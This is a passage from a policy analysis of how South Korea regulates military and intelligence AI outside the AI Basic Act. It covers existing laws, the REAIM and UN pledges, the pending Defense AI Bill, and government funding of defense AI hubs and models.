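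The risk of relabeling is at least as great in South Korea. Korean critics fear that the NIS will treat political tasks as security tasks, and the Spanish case suggests that agencies with no security role may try something similar. A decree that narrowly lists the exempt defense tasks would make this harder, since a welfare ministry could hardly claim to perform one. But the Spanish court could correct the government only because Civio knew that BOSCO existed, and secret surveillance tools seldom become known.

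Vogiatzoglou also partly answers the critics. Security agencies often lack the money and skill to build AI alone, so they buy from companies that also serve the police or civilian customers. Such a company must either comply with the EU Act or develop a separate product for security work, which may not be profitable. The exclusion might therefore have less effect in practice than its wording suggests.

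This reply holds only partly for South Korea. Korean duties are lighter than the EU's, so a supplier has even less to gain from making a separate military version. But commercial pressure doesn't affect a tool that an agency commissions for itself, such as the gait-recognition system, because the contractor has no civilian buyers to satisfy.

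## What rules apply to South Korean military and intelligence AI instead?

As of December 2026, South Korea has no statute specifically on military or intelligence AI. Older laws on intelligence work, personal data, arms procurement and war apply to the armed forces and the National Intelligence Service (NIS) whether or not they use AI. These laws forbid serious abuses, but outside weapons procurement they rarely require anyone to test a system or explain its mistakes. A defense AI bill has been before the National Assembly since January 2026.

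### Laws that already bind the agencies

The National Intelligence Service Act limits the NIS to listed tasks, including counter-espionage, counterterrorism and collecting intelligence on North Korea. An officer who interferes in politics or abuses official powers commits a crime, and the Assembly's Intelligence Committee oversees the agency, mostly in closed session. An officer who followed an opposition politician for political ends would break the law with or without face recognition. But the Act sets no accuracy standard for the software, and it gives people no right to learn that the software has mistaken them for spies.

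Since January 2024, the NIS has had no power to run criminal investigations into espionage. The police now run them, relying partly on NIS intelligence. The gait-recognition example, in which an intelligence agency passes its tool to the police, is therefore similar to how spy cases now work. But if the NIS keeps the tool and gives the police only a name, the system probably stays outside the AI Basic Act, even if the police arrest someone based on its result.

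Wiretapping has stricter rules. Under the Protection of Communications Secrets Act, the agencies need a senior judge's permission to intercept a Korean citizen's communications for national security. But the judge does not review the software that later transcribes and sorts the recordings.

The Personal Information Protection Act also has a security exception. When an agency collects or requests personal data for analysis related to national security, most of the statute does not apply, including people's rights to see their data and to challenge fully automated decisions. The agency must still use no more data than it needs, keep it for the shortest possible time, protect it and have a way to handle complaints.

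This exception depends on why an agency collected the data, whereas Article 4(2) depends on the AI's purpose. An army program that assigns recruits to units might fall outside the AI Basic Act as a defense system, but the army would hardly collect recruits' medical records for security analysis, so data protection law would still apply in full. Min's argument that real oversight of AI will come from data protection law is therefore fairly convincing for military administration, but much weaker for counter-espionage tools, where only the residual duties apply.

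For weapons, the main safeguard is procurement law. The Defense Acquisition Program Act requires testing and evaluation before the armed forces adopt a new weapon. In early 2026, the Ministry of National Defense proposed a draft amendment, *방위사업법 시행령 일부개정령안*, that would change who sits on the committee overseeing major purchases. A new assistant minister responsible for supporting AI and other advanced technology would take the seat of the ministry's force policy chief. The amendment adds no test or standard for AI systems.

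Existing military tests may also be poorly suited to AI. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain that military testing developed around hardware such as missiles and aircraft, which behave the same way under the same conditions. Engineers can't formally verify a machine-learning system in that way, so they rely on simulations and trials that reveal only some possible failures. When the system does fail, they may be unable to find out why.

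Goussac and Boulanin want governments to write their principles into the technical requirements and contracts for each system, and to publish what they expect of suppliers, such as acceptable error rates and test methods. South Korea could do much of this without a new statute. Contract terms would bind the supplier, but only the ministry could enforce them, and they wouldn't cover software that soldiers or intelligence officers write for themselves.

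International humanitarian law also binds the armed forces. South Korea is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This duty covers a targeting model that forms part of a weapon. The state does not have to publish the result, so outsiders usually cannot judge how thorough a review was.

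A recent reform bears on Kim Yong-min's 2024 question about whether AI could be used to track lawmakers during martial law. Lee Jong-yoon (이종윤, 2026), in *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화*, describes the defense ministry's report to the Assembly's National Defense Committee on 7 October 2026. The ministry's measures against another unlawful declaration of martial law include a new legal basis for soldiers to refuse unlawful orders. This could do more in such a crisis than the AI Basic Act's paperwork, because it applies before the harm occurs. But it works only if a soldier is needed to carry out the order, and a system that tracks phones automatically leaves fewer people in a position to refuse.

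### Guidelines and international pledges

Ministry guidelines and ethics principles offer weaker protection than these laws. Officials must follow a minister's directive or face discipline, but the directive generally gives outsiders no rights, and the minister can rewrite it without the Assembly's approval. Goussac and Boulanin name the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan as examples of countries with national principles for military AI. Their list, which is not meant to be complete, does not include South Korea. South Korea's most prominent commitments on military AI are international.

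In September 2024, South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including South Korea, endorsed the summit's Blueprint for Action, which calls for military AI to comply with international law, for humans to remain responsible for its use, and for appropriate human involvement in decisions on the use of force. The Blueprint is a political statement with no inspections or penalties, and each government decides what involvement is appropriate.

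South Korea and the Netherlands also sponsor a yearly United Nations resolution on military AI and international security, first adopted in 2024. On 30 October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted the third version with the support of 171 states, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. Such General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so this one commits Seoul politically to further talks but does not legally require it to change how its forces buy or use AI.

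These pledges fill little of the gap. They partly repeat the laws of war, which already bound South Korea. Their calls for human involvement go further than the AI Basic Act would have gone for most battlefield systems, but a Korean court could not enforce them as law. The pledges also concern the military domain, so they largely do not cover an intelligence agency's peacetime surveillance of Korean citizens.

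They may still have some domestic value, because lawmakers can ask why the defense ministry does not require its own contractors to follow what Korean diplomats recommend to the world. The ministry's answer would probably be hard to check, since Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how governments that are speeding up purchases of military AI put such commitments into practice.

### The Defense AI Bill

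On 27 January 2026, 33 lawmakers submitted a bill for an Act on National Defense Artificial Intelligence. Its lead sponsors are Yu Yong-weon of the People Power Party and Boo Seung-chan of the governing Democratic Party. MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026) gives this submission date, while a news agency report in Lokmat Times (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 2 February.

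According to MLex, the sponsors proposed the bill because the AI Basic Act excludes the defense sector (Article 4(2)), leaving no separate legal basis for systematically regulating how defense AI is developed, operated and kept safe. The bill would set a national strategy for developing defense AI and a framework for using it safely and responsibly. It also provides for a committee, a policy center and a research institute, and for a plan every three years.

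The bill's reported provisions mostly concern planning and promotion. Public descriptions of the bill mention safety as an aim, but they report no specific duty to test a system, keep a person in control of it or compensate someone it harms. Lokmat Times describes the bill's purpose as promoting AI in defense research and development, and quotes the bill's backers on the need for AI to work stably in military operations. However, a stable system can still misidentify people. If the final law has no binding duties, it will set up an administrative structure for defense AI but leave the people affected no better protected than they are now.

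The bill also seems to leave out the NIS. The bill's title refers only to national defense, and MLex's summary of the sponsors' explanation mentions the exclusion of defense but not of national security. The NIS reports to the President, not to the defense minister, whose ministry is promoting the bill. Military intelligence units would be easier to include because they belong to the armed forces. A law limited to the defense ministry and the armed forces would cover targeting models but not the NIS's surveillance tools, where the objection to the exclusion is strongest.

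Supporters of the bill have often also called for faster adoption of defense AI. In July 2026, Yu hosted a conference at the National Assembly with speakers from the American defense companies Shield AI and Anduril and from Korean arms makers. Ryu Eun-ju (류은주, 2026) reports in *국방 AI 골든타임, 핵심은 '속도전'* that the speakers wanted to speed up adoption and considered the usual sequence of requirements, development and testing too slow.

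Park Ji-hwan, head of the software company ThinkforBL, gave the main warning there, that it is dangerous to assume a system is safe because the AI only recommends and a human commander approves. People tend to trust a machine's suggestion, a habit known as automation bias, and a commander under pressure may approve whatever appears on the screen. Park proposed that the system show its reasons and the alternatives, and that someone be able to audit the decision afterward. This demands more than a rule that a human must sign off, and the Assembly could write it into the bill.

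Jang and Choi study the US defense department's central AI office in *AI 시대 미국 국방부 '최고 디지털 및 인공지능 사무소(CDAO)'의 등장과 역할 변화*. Their recommendations for South Korea include a single body to direct military AI strategy, ethical control over AI in weapons, and safety measures throughout its use. The bill's committee and policy center might serve as that body, but ethical control and safety measures need rules for individual systems.

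### Where the legislation stands

The defense ministry supports the bill. At a seminar on trusted defense AI on 2 September 2026, it presented law and institutions as one of the foundations of its AI program, alongside data, infrastructure and Korean-built models, according to Oh Dong-ryong (오, 2026) in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*. A longer account of the same seminar by Kim Dong-won (김, 2026), *국방부, 독자 AI 기반 '전장 특화모델' 만든다*, describes the models, computing and data in detail but does not describe any provisions for a law.

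Five weeks later, in its October report to the National Defense Committee, the ministry said it aimed to have the January bill enacted by the end of the year, citing AI safety and reliability. No committee vote on the bill was known by early December. In the spring, the committee had passed 19 defense bills in one extraordinary session, including one to support defense semiconductors, according to the defense ministry's *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation* (2026). The year-end target still looked ambitious, because after the committee, the bill would have to pass the Legislation and Judiciary Committee and the full Assembly.

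The National AI Strategy Committee's decision of 6 November 2026 improved the prospects for a separate law. Lawmakers had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The committee responded to this growth by favoring amendments to existing laws, but one of the decision's four principles is to close the legislative gap in defense and security. According to Kim Dong-won, the government will give priority to considering a separate law for this field. That is firmer than Minister Yoo's "if necessary" in 2024, but it commits the government only to considering a law and sets no deadline.

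The decision covers both excluded areas, defense and national security, but the Defense AI Bill appears to cover only defense. The government would therefore have to widen the bill or write another for the NIS, and it has not announced which it intends to do. The Committee's principles guide ministries but do not bind the Assembly, which could pass the defense bill and postpone rules for the intelligence services.

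Lawmakers could also narrow Article 4(2) itself. Members submitted nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, but none of those that Ahn Se-jun (안, 2026) describes in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* would limit the exclusion. One, from Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage AI models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety, but would not by itself bring the security agencies' own systems under the Act. Another, from Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party, would require public institutions to screen AI for security risks before using it. That could cover some of the defense ministry's office software, but a purely military system would stay outside the Act.

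### State support for defense AI

The government's AI policy covers defense, even though the Act's duties do not. The AI Basic Act requires a national AI plan every three years. The first, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), from the National AI Strategy Committee and MSIT, covers 2026 to 2028 and makes AI-based defense one of its twelve strategic areas. The presidential committee also has a defense and security subcommittee. In November 2025, its chair joined the defense minister and the services' vice chiefs of staff to review progress on military AI, according to the defense ministry's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025).

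The government can lawfully include defense in the plan because its ordinary powers let it plan and fund military technology. But doing so weakens the idea that defense AI is too separate a field for a general AI law, since the same ministry and committee promote both civilian and military AI. Under Article 4(2), however, MSIT has no power to investigate purely military systems.

Military and civilian AI also overlap in their technology. MSIT is developing a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt, and the defense ministry plans to build its own models on it. In the three stages Kim Dong-won describes, the ministry will start with a general model trained on public defense data, add unpublished data to make a model for military administration, and finally train a battlefield model on secret data to support commanders and weapons. A shared platform will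 connect these models to modules that analyze images of targets, help map the situation and recommend courses of action.

These stages could have different legal positions under Article 4(2). The foundation model also serves civilian purposes, so it remains under the Act. The battlefield model is the clearest candidate for exclusion because its training data and users are both military. The administrative model is harder to place because the same question about the decree's list applies to it as to the ministry's payroll software.

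Kang Seong-jeon (강, 2026) reports in *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용* that the ministry and the National Information Society Agency, a public body under MSIT, are preparing a platform on which the military can train AI with classified data. The platform is worth about 21.4 billion won (14 million US dollars). The government's proposed defense budget for 2027 is 73.3 trillion won, 8.2 percent more than in 2026. It includes 22.7 trillion won for improving the forces' equipment, with drones among the priorities.

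The ministry is also opening five defense AI hubs, where companies and universities can work with military data in a secure setting. The first opened on 12 October 2026 at Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, almost four weeks later than the ministry had announced in September. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) describes their work. The Pangyo hub, run with Ajou University, will train robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and detect hazardous chemicals. A hub at Yongsan in Seoul will use classified data for command and control, and one in Daejeon will work on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Busan hub will specialize in maritime logistics, and the Yangjae hub in automated target recognition for the air force.

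The defense ministry wants the hubs to bring civilian software and robotics directly to the front line, and the wording of Article 4(2) is least clear for these transfers. If a company adapts its factory robot at Pangyo to search for mines, and the army is the only user of the new version, that version could remain subject to the Act under the "and" reading but not under MSIT's. The company could also use what it learned in products for civilian customers, such as chemical plants, and would have to meet the Act's requirements for any regulated product it sold them. But MSIT might then have to assess a system whose training data and test results are military secrets.
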